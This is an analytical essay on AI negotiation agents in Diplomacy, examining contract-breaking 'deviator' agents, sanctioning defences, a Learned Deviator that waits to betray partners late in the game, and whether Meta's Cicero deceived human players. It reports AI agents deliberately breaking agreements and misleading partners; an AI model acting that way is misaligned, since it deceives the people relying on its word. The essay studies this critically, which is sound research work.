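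Simple Deviators choose their orders in the same way as non-communicating agents. Yet the first and third rows of the table show that non-communicating agents lost to Baseline Negotiators, while Simple Deviators beat them. The difference must therefore come from how the contracts change other players' orders. A partner holds back an attack or lends its support, and it plans the rest of its turn around a wrong prediction of what the deviator will do. Under Propose-Choose, it has also used up its only contract for the turn, which it could have made with a reliable player.

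### Deviation, lying and changing one's mind

Anyone who has the contract and the orders can identify a deviation without knowing the player's intentions. Whether someone lied, however, depends on what they were thinking when they spoke. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of cases in which AI systems mislead people, gives the traditional definition of lying as saying something you believe is false, intending the listener to believe it. It also cites a broader definition from the philosopher Roy Sorensen, who counts any assertion the speaker does not believe.

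Suppose a human playing Italy promises France to stay out of Marseilles. The player is lying if they already plan to move there when they make the promise, but they deviate from the agreement only if they then order a unit to move there.

| Case | Plan when promising | Orders | Deviation? | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept promise | Stay out | Stay out | No | No |
| Change of mind | Stay out | Attack | Yes | No |
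| Lie | Attack | Attack | Yes | Yes |
| Lie that comes true | Attack | Stay out, because Austria has become a threat | No | Yes |
| Planned deception | Attack, and promise peace so that France leaves Marseilles empty | Attack | Yes | Yes |

Researchers differ on where breaking an agreement becomes deception. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) discuss a German player who agrees with England to move to Sweden, then goes to Denmark to defend against France without telling England. They accept that Germany may not have intended to deceive, but still class the episode as deception because England continues to believe the promise and may act on it.

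The two deviators come closest to the change of mind in the table, though no row fits them exactly. They have not yet chosen their orders when they sign a contract, so they have no hidden plan for it to contradict, but they also have no earlier decision to change.

The deviators are furthest from planned deception, because they never look for an agreement in order to exploit it. RSS and MBDS value a contract on the assumption that both sides will keep it. In the example, France proposes peace because it expects 17% with the agreement and 14% without it. It computes the 20% it could get by breaking the agreement only after the talks are over. Another contract might give France 13% if both sides kept it and 22% if France alone broke it. An agent that planned to break the contract would sign it, but both deviators would turn it down, as a Baseline Negotiator would. An agent that looked for such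 contracts could probably take even more from the Baseline Negotiators than the Conditional Deviator did.

### How well "honest" and "truthful" fit

Kramár and colleagues put "honesty" in their title and write of "truthful" communication, agents that make "false promises", and the risk that agents "misrepresent intentions". On the traditional definition of lying, the last two phrases overstate what these deviators do. When a deviator makes an agreement, no part of its program represents the coming breach, so it has no intention to misrepresent.

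Sorensen's definition cannot separate the two agents that break contracts from the Baseline Negotiator, which never does. All three run the same code during the talks, and none has chosen its orders at that point. If an agent that has not chosen its orders can hardly believe that it will keep its promise, the definition counts all three as liars. Any definition that looks only at what happens in the program while it negotiates has to treat them alike.

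One could reasonably reply that a person who drops every promise as soon as it stops benefiting him, and who knows this about himself, is insincere whenever he promises anything, even if he has no particular betrayal in mind. The Conditional Deviator has such a rule from the start. Some philosophers define beliefs and desires by how a system is disposed to act, and Park and colleagues think some AI systems may have them under such definitions. One could then say the Conditional Deviator has a standing readiness to break its word. But its negotiation code doesn't use that readiness, whereas a person in the same position could hardly avoid doing so.

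Park and colleagues' own definition of deception is broader and fits much better. They define it as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth, and they deliberately do not require the system to have beliefs or goals. A Conditional Deviator regularly leaves its partners with wrong predictions and wins more games as a result. If a partner's sampled guesses count as beliefs, this behavior is deceptive by their definition. But it is not the "learned deception" the survey mainly covers, because programmers wrote the rule that produces it.

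Park and colleagues also split an honest commitment into two parts. The speaker has to be sincere when making it and has to uphold it afterwards. The contract experiments vary and measure only the second part. In practice, "honest" in the paper means that an agent keeps its contracts, and "truthful" means that its actions match what it agreed to do. Those uses are defensible as long as nobody reads them as findings about sincerity.

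### Lies that players labelled themselves

Researchers can ask human players whether they are lying. In a study published in 2020, Peskov and colleagues had players in twelve games of Diplomacy mark whether each private message they sent contained a lie. The label records what the sender thought when sending the message, so a player who promises support in good faith and withdraws it an hour later has broken an agreement without lying.

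*Should I Trust You?* (2025), a study of detecting deception in negotiations, sorted the lies in these games by type. Deceptive statements about moves, the closest equivalent to a broken contract, made up less than 1.7% of all messages. In a sample of 1,000 messages from the same collection, 80 contained lies of any type. If that sample is typical, only about a fifth of the lies concerned moves. In similar games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran later, players could also mark false claims about other players and evasive answers about the state of an alliance.

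Agents in the contract experiments can't invent a rumour about Austria or feign enthusiasm for an alliance, because the protocols have no messages for such things. An agent that keeps every contract is reliable about its next move, which is a small part of what human players mean by honesty in Diplomacy.

### Cicero, whose plans could change after it spoke

Cicero, an agent built by Meta, could mislead in many more ways because it negotiated with people in ordinary English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero scored 25.8% on average in 40 online games, against 12.4% for its human opponents. Its planning program first works out intended actions for Cicero and for the player it is writing to, and its language model then writes a message to match. For the current turn, Cicero's intended action is the one it plans to play when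 the message is written.

The planner revises these intentions every time Cicero sends or receives a message, and Cicero plays the latest version at the end of the turn. A message to England may therefore be accurate when Cicero sends it and out of date after the next message from Germany. The planner gives only a little weight to actions that fit the conversation, so Cicero can depart from what it told other players when another action looks better. Its intentions for later turns come from a model that imitates human players, and no separate plan supports a promise of lasting friendship.

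In theory, this design passes the first part of Park and colleagues' test, but it's unclear whether it passes the second. Bakhtin and colleagues called Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked with, and Mike Lewis, a member of the team, wrote that it would "never intentionally backstab". Park and colleagues disagreed after going through the published games. In one of them Cicero, playing France, arranged with Germany to move into the North Sea, then told England that it would help defend the North Sea, and afterwards told Germany that England believed this. They argue that Cicero can't have changed its mind, because it planned to betray England before making the promise.

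The order of the messages supports Park and colleagues, but it leaves another explanation open. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero sometimes sent messages that contradicted its own plans. They built a filter to stop these messages, and in a test on about a thousand messages it caught 65% of the ones it should have. The promise to England could have been such an error. England would have been misled either way, which matters more than the cause under Park and colleagues' definition of deception. But a few exchanges aren't enough to show how often this happened.

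Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to count broken commitments in 24 games they ran between people and copies of Cicero. Each game had two to four human players, who knew that at least one opponent was a machine. Cicero won 20 of the games. The researchers used a program to translate messages into promised moves, then compared these with the final orders. They treated a commitment as broken if the promised action was missing from the orders, much as the contract experiments define a deviation.

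| Sender and recipient | Messages | Apparent broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

By this measure, Cicero broke its word to people about half as often as they broke theirs to one another. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because only about half of the cases the program flagged were real, and it missed roughly three in ten real cases. It also could not detect promises about alliances. Cicero sent around 200 messages per player per game, compared with about 107 for a human, which lowers any rate per message. Per player per game, the program flagged almost as many cases for Cicero (about 1.3) as for the humans (about 1.4).

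The human players, however, suspected a lie in 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero and in 7.1% of those from other people. They were poor judges. In messages between humans, only five of their suspicions matched a message that the sender had labelled as a lie. They also lied more often to Cicero, labelling 273 of their messages to it as lies (about 5%), compared with 45 of those to other humans (about 2%).

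The human players admitted to 318 lies, more than three times the 98 broken commitments that the program attributed to them. When players can say whatever they like, what they intend, what they do and what others suspect can all differ. With a formal contract, an agent can be certain that its partner has broken a promise, but it still can't tell whether the partner planned the betrayal or changed its mind.

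## Two responses to a broken agreement: refusing to deal and sanctioning

Baseline Negotiators are easy to exploit because they will sign a new contract with a player who has just cheated them. Kramár and colleagues therefore built two "defensive agents" that keep track of breaches. Both play exactly like a Baseline Negotiator until someone breaks a contract with them. The Binary Negotiator then makes no more contracts with that player. The Sanctioning Agent goes further and tries to lower the player's chance of winning, even if this also lowers its own.

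### What counts as an offence

At the end of each turn, a defensive agent compares each partner's orders with the contract they signed. If a partner has broken the contract, the agent treats that partner as an offender for the rest of the game and behaves as before towards everyone else.

A defensive agent checks only its own contracts. If France breaks a peace with Italy, Italy will respond, but Austria may sign a contract with France on the next turn. France can therefore cheat each of the other six players once. Under Propose-Choose this takes at least six turns, because a player can have only one contract at a time. Under Mutual Proposal, France might have peace contracts with several neighbors and break more than one in a single turn.

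Defensive agents have no way to organize a joint response to a deviator. Several of them turn on the same player only if that player has broken an agreement with each of them. Kramár and colleagues nevertheless describe these agents as working as a group to repel deviators.

Because the terms of a contract are exact, the agents never accuse an honest partner of a breach or miss a real one. The program that checked Cicero's promises often made these mistakes.

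The agents also never forgive. A trivial breach has the same effect as a devastating one, and the offender can't apologize or compensate the victim. Game theorists call a strategy that permanently ends cooperation after one offence a grim trigger. It is safe here because two defensive agents never break a contract with each other, even by accident. It could do a lot of damage if players occasionally broke contracts by accident or saw a breach where there was none. If two honest players signed 50 contracts in a game, and each contract had a 1% chance of such an error, the pair would have about a 40% chance of permanently ending their cooperation.

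### Refusing to deal

Under Mutual Proposal, a Binary Negotiator never again proposes peace to an offender. Under Propose-Choose, it never again picks a contract with the offender, whichever of them proposed it. It still chooses its orders to maximize its own chance of winning, so it attacks the offender only when that looks like its best move. It can attack more freely than before because it no longer has a Peace contract to respect.

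Shunning protects the victim well against a habitual cheat, though Bachrach and Kramár call it a mild reaction. In the earlier example of France and Italy, refusing to sign again returns both countries to 14%, so France loses 6 points and Italy regains 3. Italy would want to refuse even if it had no interest in punishing France. Shunning leaves the victim worse off only if the offender would have kept enough of its later contracts to make them worthwhile.

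In the games with binding contracts, a single silent agent among six negotiators won well below an even share of games under both protocols, which gives a rough idea of how much exclusion can hurt. A lone deviator that has cheated all six Binary Negotiators is in a similar position for the rest of the game, because it has nobody left to deal with while the others can still deal with one another. But it keeps whatever it gained from its breaches, so it may do better overall than an agent that was silent from the start.

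### The sanctioning score

A Sanctioning Agent changes what it is trying to achieve. After player j has broken a contract with agent i, the agent no longer ranks its candidate actions by its own chance of winning alone. Its score for the next position, s′, becomes

V_i(s′) − αV_j(s′),

where V_i and V_j are the agent's and the offender's estimated chances of winning and α is a number, zero or larger, that sets how much weight the agent gives to hurting the offender. The rest of SBR works as before.

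Here is an invented example with three candidate actions.

| Action | Agent's chance | Offender's chance | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 1 | Score at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.02 | −0.22 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.20 |

With α = 0, the agent ignores the offender's chance of winning and picks A, as a Baseline Negotiator would. With α = 1, the value Kramár and colleagues used, it picks B, which lowers its own chance of winning by 0.02 and the offender's by 0.10 compared with A. With α = 2, it picks C, which gives it half its chance under A. As α grows without limit, the agent aims only to minimize the offender's chance of winning.

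One can read α as the most the agent will lose for each unit of loss it inflicts on the offender. It prefers B to A if its own loss is less than α times the offender's loss. Here that means 0.02 < α × 0.10, so any α above 0.2 is enough. At α = 1 the agent accepts any sanction that makes the offender lose more than the agent does. If none of the agent's orders can affect the offender, for example because it is on the far side of the board, the second part of the score is the same for every action and the agent plays normally.

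The sanction benefits the other five players. If all seven players' chances add up to 1, those five share 0.50 after action A and 0.62 after action B. The extra 0.12 is the 0.02 that the sanctioner gives up plus the 0.10 that the offender loses.

### Sanctions during the negotiations

The modified score also affects which contracts a Sanctioning Agent accepts. At α = 1, a contract that raises both its own chance of winning and the offender's by 3 percentage points leaves the score unchanged, so the agent has no reason to accept it. A contract with a third player becomes more attractive if it also lowers the offender's chance.

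Kramár and colleagues write that a defensive agent never reaches another agreement with a player who has cheated it. For the Binary Negotiator, this follows from its rule. The Sanctioning Agent's score, taken alone, would still allow a contract from which the agent gained more than the offender, so such contracts should be rare but not impossible. Under Propose-Choose, the score affects which contract the agent chooses but not which contracts it proposes, so the agent can propose a contract to the offender and then reject it.

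A Sanctioning Agent keeps all its contracts, even when a breach would let it punish an offender more effectively.

### More than one offender

If several players have cheated the agent, it subtracts α times each one's chances from its own. With two offenders, j and k, the score is V_i − αV_j − αV_k.

Suppose a second player in the example has also broken a contract with the agent, and has a 0.10 chance of winning after action A, 0.12 after B and 0.04 after C. At α = 1 the scores become −0.20, −0.14 and −0.09, so the agent now picks C. Sanctioning one offender lowered the agent's own chance of winning by 0.02, but sanctioning both lowers it by 0.10. Kramár and colleagues also say that sanctioning hurts the agent doing it more when many agents break their agreements.

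The cost does not have to keep rising with every new offender, however. Let O be the offenders' total chance of winning and N the total for the other players who have not cheated the agent. Since V_i + O + N = 1, the score at α = 1 is

V_i − O = 2V_i + N − 1.

The agent therefore plays as if its own victory were worth twice as much as a victory by any player who has not cheated it. If all six opponents have cheated it, N is zero and the score is 2V_i − 1, which is highest for the action that gives the agent its best chance of winning. It then picks the same orders as an agent that never sanctions anyone, because it has no reason to sacrifice its own chances to help another player. By that point the breaches themselves have probably already done it considerable harm.

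### Games against Conditional Deviators

Kramár and colleagues tested the two types of defensive agent separately, in games where one to six players were Conditional Deviators and the rest were defensive agents. They ran every mixture under both protocols. For comparison, Conditional Deviators had won two or three times as often as Baseline Negotiators.

Binary Negotiators reduced this advantage considerably under both protocols. When there were only a few of them, the deviators could still win more often, but by a much smaller margin than against Baseline Negotiators. In other mixtures, the Binary Negotiators won more often.

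Sanctioning Agents did better still. When they outnumbered the deviators, with at most three deviators at the table, each sanctioner won much more often than each deviator. Kramár and colleagues do not claim a similar advantage for sanctioners in the minority.

Each game has only one win to share out, so a lower winrate ratio for the deviators means more wins for the defenders. If sanctioning agents lower this ratio more than agents that only refuse to deal, they also win more often against the same number of deviators.

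Binary Negotiators and Sanctioning Agents never played in the same game, so this comparison is between groups. It does not show whether an individual sanctioner would have won more by leaving the punishment to others.

### Why the mix of players matters

A lone deviator among six defensive agents has no partners left once it has cheated all of them, while the six defenders still form fifteen pairs that can safely make agreements. If the defenders are Sanctioning Agents, all six also choose their orders partly to hurt the deviator, and a small sacrifice by each can add up to a serious loss for it.

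When six deviators play against one defensive agent, however, each deviator faces retaliation from at most one player. The defensive agent may suffer six separate breaches before it learns whom to avoid, and it then has no reliable partner left. The deviators can keep making contracts with one another because Conditional Deviators keep no record of breaches.

Between these extremes, the number of safe pairs falls quickly, from ten with two deviators to six with three and three with four. With more defenders, each deviator faces more retaliation, and each defender suffers fewer breaches and has more partners who keep their word. A majority of defenders is therefore partly a proxy for these changes, which the experiment doesn't separate. No rule in the agents' programs depends on having a majority, so the change at four defenders may reflect the strength of these particular agents in this game.

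The geography of the board probably matters as well. The researchers drew on earlier work on the evolution of cooperation, much of which studies players who repeat the same simple game. A victim in such a game can normally retaliate in the next round just by withholding cooperation, but in Diplomacy a breach can leave the victim with too few units to retaliate.

### No cost among reliable players

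Adopting either defence doesn't weaken an agent when everyone keeps their agreements. Two defensive agents play together exactly as two Baseline Negotiators would, because neither breaks an agreement and triggers the other's response. Defensive agents also keep their full advantage over non-communicating agents, which make no agreements to break.

This is partly because the agents detect breaches perfectly. If they had to spend resources monitoring their partners, or sometimes accused the wrong player, being ready to retaliate would put them at a disadvantage even when nobody cheated. People who punish one another often face these problems.

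### Agreements with and without a sword

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that covenants without the sword are only words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this idea on people sharing a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, a forest or a groundwater basin. Each user gains by taking more, but this leaves less for the others. Political theorists often assume that users cannot make believable promises to hold back unless an outside authority enforces them.

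The experiments covered three arrangements. In the first, participants could talk, once or repeatedly, but could not sanction one another. In the second, they had repeated opportunities to sanction one another but could not talk. In the third, they talked once and then had repeated opportunities to sanction one another. In related experiments, the same three researchers gave each participant 10 or 25 tokens to invest and ran ten rounds without communication before letting people talk face to face between rounds.

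In this research, people who could not communicate overused the resource. Talking alone reduced the overuse and raised their joint earnings, although nothing held them to what they said. Ostrom and colleagues concluded that "Self-Governance Is Possible", as they put it in their subtitle. In a later experiment by researchers at Arizona State University and Indiana University, including Ostrom, participants moved figures around a computerized landscape to collect tokens. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports that communication again did more than penalties.

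In Diplomacy, by contrast, Baseline Negotiators relied on agreements alone and lost heavily to deviators. One reason may be that people often keep a promise when breaking it would gain them little, whereas a Conditional Deviator breaks its contract for any estimated gain, however small. Another possible reason is that a well-managed fishery can leave all its users better off, unlike a contract in Diplomacy.

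Sanctioning Agents come closest to the third arrangement, in which people made an agreement and then enforced it themselves. They have no equivalent of the second, because they sanction only players who have broken a contract with them, and not players who attack them without having promised anything.

### Costly punishment among people

In 2002 the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published an experiment on whether people will pay to punish others. Macmillan's textbook summary, *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, explains the design. Each of four players received 20 money units and decided how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters then increased the pool and divided it equally among all four, regardless of how much each had contributed. A player earned most by contributing nothing, although the group earned most if everyone contributed everything.

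In one condition, players could punish someone who had contributed little by giving up one unit of their own to take three from that person. Contributions rose from round to round when players could punish and fell when they could not. Players played six rounds with punishment and six without, and the groups changed after every round, so nobody could expect to benefit later from getting a particular player to contribute more.

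Elster (2005) explains why such punishment can count as altruistic, at least in its consequences. If A accepts a loss to punish B for failing to cooperate, B may cooperate more in a later game with C, which benefits C. In Diplomacy, by contrast, the same seven players stay together until the end of the game, and the other players can benefit at once because they gain any chance of winning that the sanctioner and the offender lose.

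The amount a punisher gives up also differs. Fehr and Gächter fixed it at one unit for every three taken away, so a player who chose to punish acted like an agent with an α of at least one third. A Sanctioning Agent with α = 1 would give up as much as one unit for each unit it took away, though the actual rate depends on the position and can be much better. Fehr and Gächter attributed people's willingness to pay mainly to negative emotions towards those who did not cooperate, whereas researchers chose the Diplomacy agents' α and wrote the rule that applies it.

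People also changed their behavior when they faced punishment, which is why contributions rose. Conditional Deviators cannot, because they follow the same rule after being sanctioned as before. In these games, sanctions therefore made breaking contracts less profitable but did not deter it. To test whether the threat of sanctions would lead a deviator to keep more of its contracts, the researchers needed one whose rule they could adjust in response to that threat.

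## Choosing the moment to break an agreement

A Conditional Deviator breaks a contract for any estimated gain, so against Sanctioning Agents it usually provokes retaliation early, when they have most of the game left to punish it. Because a Sanctioning Agent punishes a deviator for the rest of the game, the deviator has only one real chance to cheat it. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a deviator that can wait, and looked for the best turn for it to break the contract.

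The resulting agent, the Learned Deviator, keeps all its contracts until the first turn when it has enough to gain from a breach and its partners have little power to retaliate. It then behaves as a Conditional Deviator for the rest of the game. The researchers wrote this rule by hand and tuned only its two thresholds, one for the gain and one for the partners' power.

### Measuring the gain and the danger

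A Conditional Deviator estimates φ, its immediate gain from breaking an agreement, and breaks the agreement if φ is positive. A Learned Deviator waits until φ exceeds a threshold, t_φ. A threshold above zero also filters out some apparent gains that come only from noise in the sampled scores.

The danger is ψ, an estimate of how much harm the partners could do in return. Let c* be the agent's best action overall. Let Q_i be the agent's own estimated chance of winning after c*, and let Q_j* be the chance of its strongest contract partner, j*. Then

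ψ = min(Q_j*, 1 − Q_i − Q_j*).

The agent starts breaking contracts on the first turn when φ > t_φ and ψ < t_ψ.

The first term in the minimum is the strongest partner's chance of winning. Kramár and colleagues use this chance to measure power because a player who is likely to win usually has many well-placed units, which it could also use to retaliate. If even the strongest partner is unlikely to win, the deviator can cheat fairly safely.

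The second term is the combined chance of every player except the deviator and that partner. It is small when the partner is the deviator's only serious rival. That partner already wants to hold the deviator back, so a breach gives it little extra reason to attack. With only two contenders left, the sanction has no effect, because whatever raises the partner's chance already lowers the deviator's by the same amount.

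The invented positions below show how the two measures work together when the thresholds are t_φ = 0.05 and t_ψ = 0.10. The first is the earlier example in which France moves into Piedmont.

| Position | Deviator's chance if it complies | Deviator's chance if it breaks | Strongest partner after the breach | All others after the breach | φ | ψ | Breaks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, seven similar powers | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.11 | No |
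| Three strong powers left | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.28 | No |
| Late, with a weak partner | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Two contenders left | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | Yes |
| The breach wins the game | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | Yes |

The danger is highest in the second position, where the partner is strong and could still choose to concentrate on the third power instead, so it does not fall steadily as the game goes on. In the last position, the deviator needs one more supply centre to win, but its contract forbids the attack that would capture it. A breach that wins at once automatically passes the test on ψ because no other power has any chance left.

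Anthony and colleagues note that two-player situations are rare in Diplomacy, and two players who are the only contenders have little reason to make an agreement, because one can gain only what the other loses. The two-contender case is still useful as a limit, because ψ falls towards zero as the other powers weaken, well before the last of them is eliminated.

ψ is a crude measure of danger. It counts only the strongest partner, so breaking peace with three neighbors who each have a 10% chance looks no riskier than breaking peace with one of them. It also leaves out how far away the partner's units are and how many turns the partner will have to use them.

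### Tuning the two thresholds

With certain thresholds, the Learned Deviator behaves like one of two agents from the earlier experiments. If t_ψ is zero, ψ can never fall below it, so the agent never breaks a contract. ψ cannot exceed 0.5, so if t_φ is zero and t_ψ is above 0.5, the agent is a Conditional Deviator from the first turn. The search over thresholds therefore covers behavior ranging from never breaking contracts to breaking them habitually.

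Against six Sanctioning Agents, an agent that never breaks a contract plays exactly as they do, so its winrate ratio should be 1. A lone Conditional Deviator wins much less often than each of the six. The search tests whether a setting between these two extremes can raise the ratio above 1.

Kramár and colleagues ran a separate grid search for each protocol, with more than 40,000 games for each pair of thresholds. The agents in these games chose actions using half as many guesses and half as many candidates as in the earlier experiments, so the ratios are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. The researchers say that more elaborate search methods would also have worked.

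The two thresholds stay fixed during a game, whatever happens to the agent. But the search tunes them by comparing complete games, so they reflect everything that follows a breach, including revenge that SBR misses. This partly makes up for the agent looking only one turn ahead.

The best settings gave these results.

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Deviator's wins compared with each Sanctioning Agent's | 1.7% more | 1.0% more |
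| Average turn on which the deviator broke a contract | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of the games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of the games with a breach that the deviator won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Share of its contracts that the deviator kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |

### A very small advantage

With a ratio of 1.017 under Mutual Proposal, the deviator wins about 14.5% of games, compared with an even share of 14.3%. That is about one extra win in 480 games. Under Propose-Choose, it wins about 14.4%, or about one extra win in 820 games.

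Differences this small are hard to measure even with 40,000 games. A player who wins 14.5% of them has a 95% margin of error of about 0.35 percentage points, or about 0.028 on the ratio. The intervals are therefore roughly 0.989 to 1.045 for Mutual Proposal and 0.982 to 1.038 for Propose-Choose. Both include 1, so neither result alone clearly shows a difference between the deviator and an agent that never breaks a contract. Excluding 1 would take about 110,000 games for a ratio of 1.017 and over 300,000 for 1.010.

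The researchers also picked the best cell of a grid after seeing the results, and the best of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. If five settings were all exactly as good as keeping every contract, the highest-scoring one would show a ratio of about 1.017 on average with this many games for each. If the published advantages come from the same games used to choose the best settings, chance could account for all of them.

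Kramár and colleagues show the 95% interval for every cell as a pair of colored circles, blue for ratios above 1 and red for ratios below. If both circles in the best cell are blue, its whole interval is above 1. But the interval accounts only for chance within that cell, not for the bias from picking that cell for its high ratio. Playing new games with the chosen thresholds would be a better test.

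It is still plausible that breaking agreements gives a small real advantage. Some breaches win the game immediately, and an agent that broke its contracts only in those positions could hardly do worse than one that never broke them. But the data are much stronger evidence that any advantage is small than that one exists. Even at the top of the rough interval for Mutual Proposal, the deviator would win only about 14.8% of games, a far smaller advantage than Conditional Deviators gained against Baseline Negotiators.

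Kramár and colleagues attribute the deviator's restraint to the sanctions. The tuning does not separate the effect of the sanctions from the effect of losing future contracts, because a Sanctioning Agent imposes both. Repeating the tuning against Binary Negotiators would show how much of the restraint depends on active punishment.

### Winning half of the games with a breach

The deviator won 53.1% of the games in which it broke a contract under Mutual Proposal and 52.6% under Propose-Choose, more than three and a half times an even share. The agent breaks its contracts only in selected positions, and in many of them it was probably close to winning already. The benefit of breaking contracts is therefore the difference between these win rates and how often it would have won the same games by keeping them.

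Until its first breach, the Learned Deviator plays exactly as a Baseline Negotiator would, so its entire advantage must come from the games in which it breaks a contract. Under Mutual Proposal, this advantage is about 0.21 percentage points over all games. As a rough estimate, if the deviator broke a contract in one game out of ten, the breaches would have to add about 2.1 points to its winrate in those games, and it would have won about 51% of them without the breaches.

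Kramár and colleagues say that such games were few. The share of these games can't exceed about 27%, because otherwise the wins in them would exceed the deviator's total. The estimate for several possible shares follows.

| Share of games with a breach | Wins in those games without a breach, Mutual Proposal | Wins in those games without a breach, Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.1% | 52.0% |
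| 10% | 51.0% | 51.4% |
| 5% | 48.9% | 50.2% |
| 2% | 42.7% | 46.5% |

These estimates rely on the measured advantages, so they are just as uncertain. They suggest that, unless breaches were very rare, a breach improved the deviator's chances by a few percentage points in a game it already had a good chance of winning. The deviator also failed to win nearly half of the games in which it broke a contract.

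### What 99.8% of contracts kept can hide

An agent can keep almost all its contracts and still win a game by breaking one. Suppose a deviator signs 100 contracts in each of five games. It keeps them all in the first four games, then wins the fifth by breaking one contract on the last turn. It has kept 99.8% of its 500 contracts, but betrayal decided one of the five games.

The percentage is high partly because an agent can sign many contracts in a long game. Under Mutual Proposal it may sign up to six per turn, many of which barely restrict it. A Peace contract with a power it had no plan to attack counts as much as one that saves its partner from defeat. Under Propose-Choose it can sign at most one per turn, but that contract fixes all its orders. The two percentages therefore measure different things, and the gap of a tenth of a point between them is weak evidence of which protocol makes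 agents more reliable.

The deviator's rule makes it keep every contract until it reaches its thresholds, however much it would gain from a breach. After that, it breaks any contract it estimates is worth breaking. The percentage therefore also doesn't reflect a fresh decision on each contract.

Kramár and colleagues conclude that the communication in these games was almost entirely truthful, which is correct if one counts contracts. But a partner deciding whether to rely on the deviator needs to know how likely it is to break the next contract when a breach would do serious damage. That likelihood could be high even if the overall breach rate is 0.2%.

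### Why the breaches come late

In games with a breach, the average breach came 19 turns before the average end of the game under Mutual Proposal and 17 turns before it under Propose-Choose. In both cases, more than four-fifths of the average game had passed. The first breach may have come somewhat earlier than the average, which may include later breaches because the deviator continues as a Conditional Deviator. Games with a breach may be longer than other games, because a quick win by another player leaves the deviator no time to reach its thresholds.

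Breaking an agreement becomes more attractive later in the game, because the other players have less time to punish it. As an invented example, suppose a breach immediately raises the deviator's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, and lost contracts and sanctions then lower that chance by half a point per turn. The deviator would lose 30 points in total if it broke the agreement with 60 turns left, but only 4 with 8 turns left, so only the later breach would be worthwhile. Real losses would not build up so evenly.

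Also, fewer players can take revenge later in the game, because some powers have lost all their units and others have too few to threaten the leader. A Sanctioning Agent with only two units has few orders that could hurt the deviator.

The gains from breaking an agreement are probably larger late in the game. Early on, when each of the seven powers has about a 14% chance of winning, a single turn rarely changes anyone's chance by much, but a single attack can decide the game once a leader is one supply centre short of victory. A high threshold on φ alone would therefore delay most breaches, even if nobody retaliated.

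The agents' networks receive the season but not the year, so the agents cannot time a breach by counting the turns that remain. Their thresholds respond instead to the balance of power on the board, which changes as the game nears its end. The average breach came at turn 101. Each game year has two rounds of movement, so that is about 50 years if only those rounds count as turns, and fewer if retreats and builds count too. Anthony and colleagues stopped their games after about 80 years. If the later study used a similar limit, the average breach came well before it.

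### Late betrayal among human players

Kramár and colleagues find it striking that people sometimes play similarly, keeping their promises for a long time and then breaking one at a crucial moment late in the game. They cite *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015), a study of 249 online Diplomacy games with 145,000 messages. The study provides good evidence that players betray long-standing allies, but it does not measure how late in the game they do so.

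Niculae and colleagues define betrayal by what players do on the board. Two players are friends if they have supported each other's units with at least two consecutive, reciprocated acts over at least three seasons (rounds of talks and moves). The friendship ends in betrayal if at least two hostile acts follow, such as invading the friend's territory or supporting the friend's enemy. The player who commits the first hostile act is the betrayer. This definition requires no explicit promise, so a player can betray a friend without breaking any agreement.

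Kramár and colleagues give an example in which Germany and Austria have been good allies for most of the game. Germany proposes a joint plan, and Austria accepts it warmly and then invades German territory. This fits the pattern the researchers describe, but it is a single case.

The study's overall figures are harder to fit to that pattern. A friendship that had lasted two seasons had a 35% chance of ending, compared with 23% for one that had lasted ten seasons or more. If players typically kept faith until a late betrayal, one might expect friendships to become more likely to end as they aged. But a friendship's age doesn't show how far the game has progressed, since two players may become friends in the tenth year. The pairs that last may also be those with the least to gain from attacking each other.

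The researchers' main comparison cannot settle the question either, because they matched each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length at a similar point in the game. This was sensible for a study of language, since it kept differences in timing from being mistaken for differences in wording, but it also removed the information needed to study timing.

"Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal" found faint warnings in human players' messages. Future betrayers were more positive than players in lasting friendships, and talked less about future plans than their victims did. A program using such cues judged whether a friendship would end in betrayal or last, and was right for 57% of seasons, compared with 52% by chance. The victims had missed the signs, since they were still helping the player who was about to attack them.

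A Learned Deviator gives no such signs, because it negotiates and plays exactly as a reliable agent does until its first breach. But its victims use the same policy and value function as the deviator. Unlike human players, they could therefore estimate φ and ψ from the deviator's side and refuse a contract when a breach looked too attractive, though none of the defensive agents does this.

Kramár and colleagues suggest that the game's design may explain why the Learned Deviator resembles people. It makes breaking an agreement advantageous when the victim can hardly respond, so people and programs trying to win may arrive at the same strategy. The researchers also note that they did nothing to keep the agents' play close to human play after the initial imitation.

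This explanation is reasonable, but the resemblance is weaker evidence for it than it may seem. The researchers had already designed the deviator's rule to wait for a large gain and a weak victim, and the search only determined how long to wait. The search could have selected early breaches or none at all, so the result is somewhat informative, but it could not have found a different kind of betrayal, such as cheating a distant power early because that power would struggle to strike back. The networks also began by imitating human games, so some human habits may have survived the later training.

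According to Wongkamjan and colleagues, human betrayers often arrange their units for the attack in advance and hide their aims with carefully worded messages. The Learned Deviator makes no such preparations and starts breaking contracts only when the position happens to pass its two thresholds.

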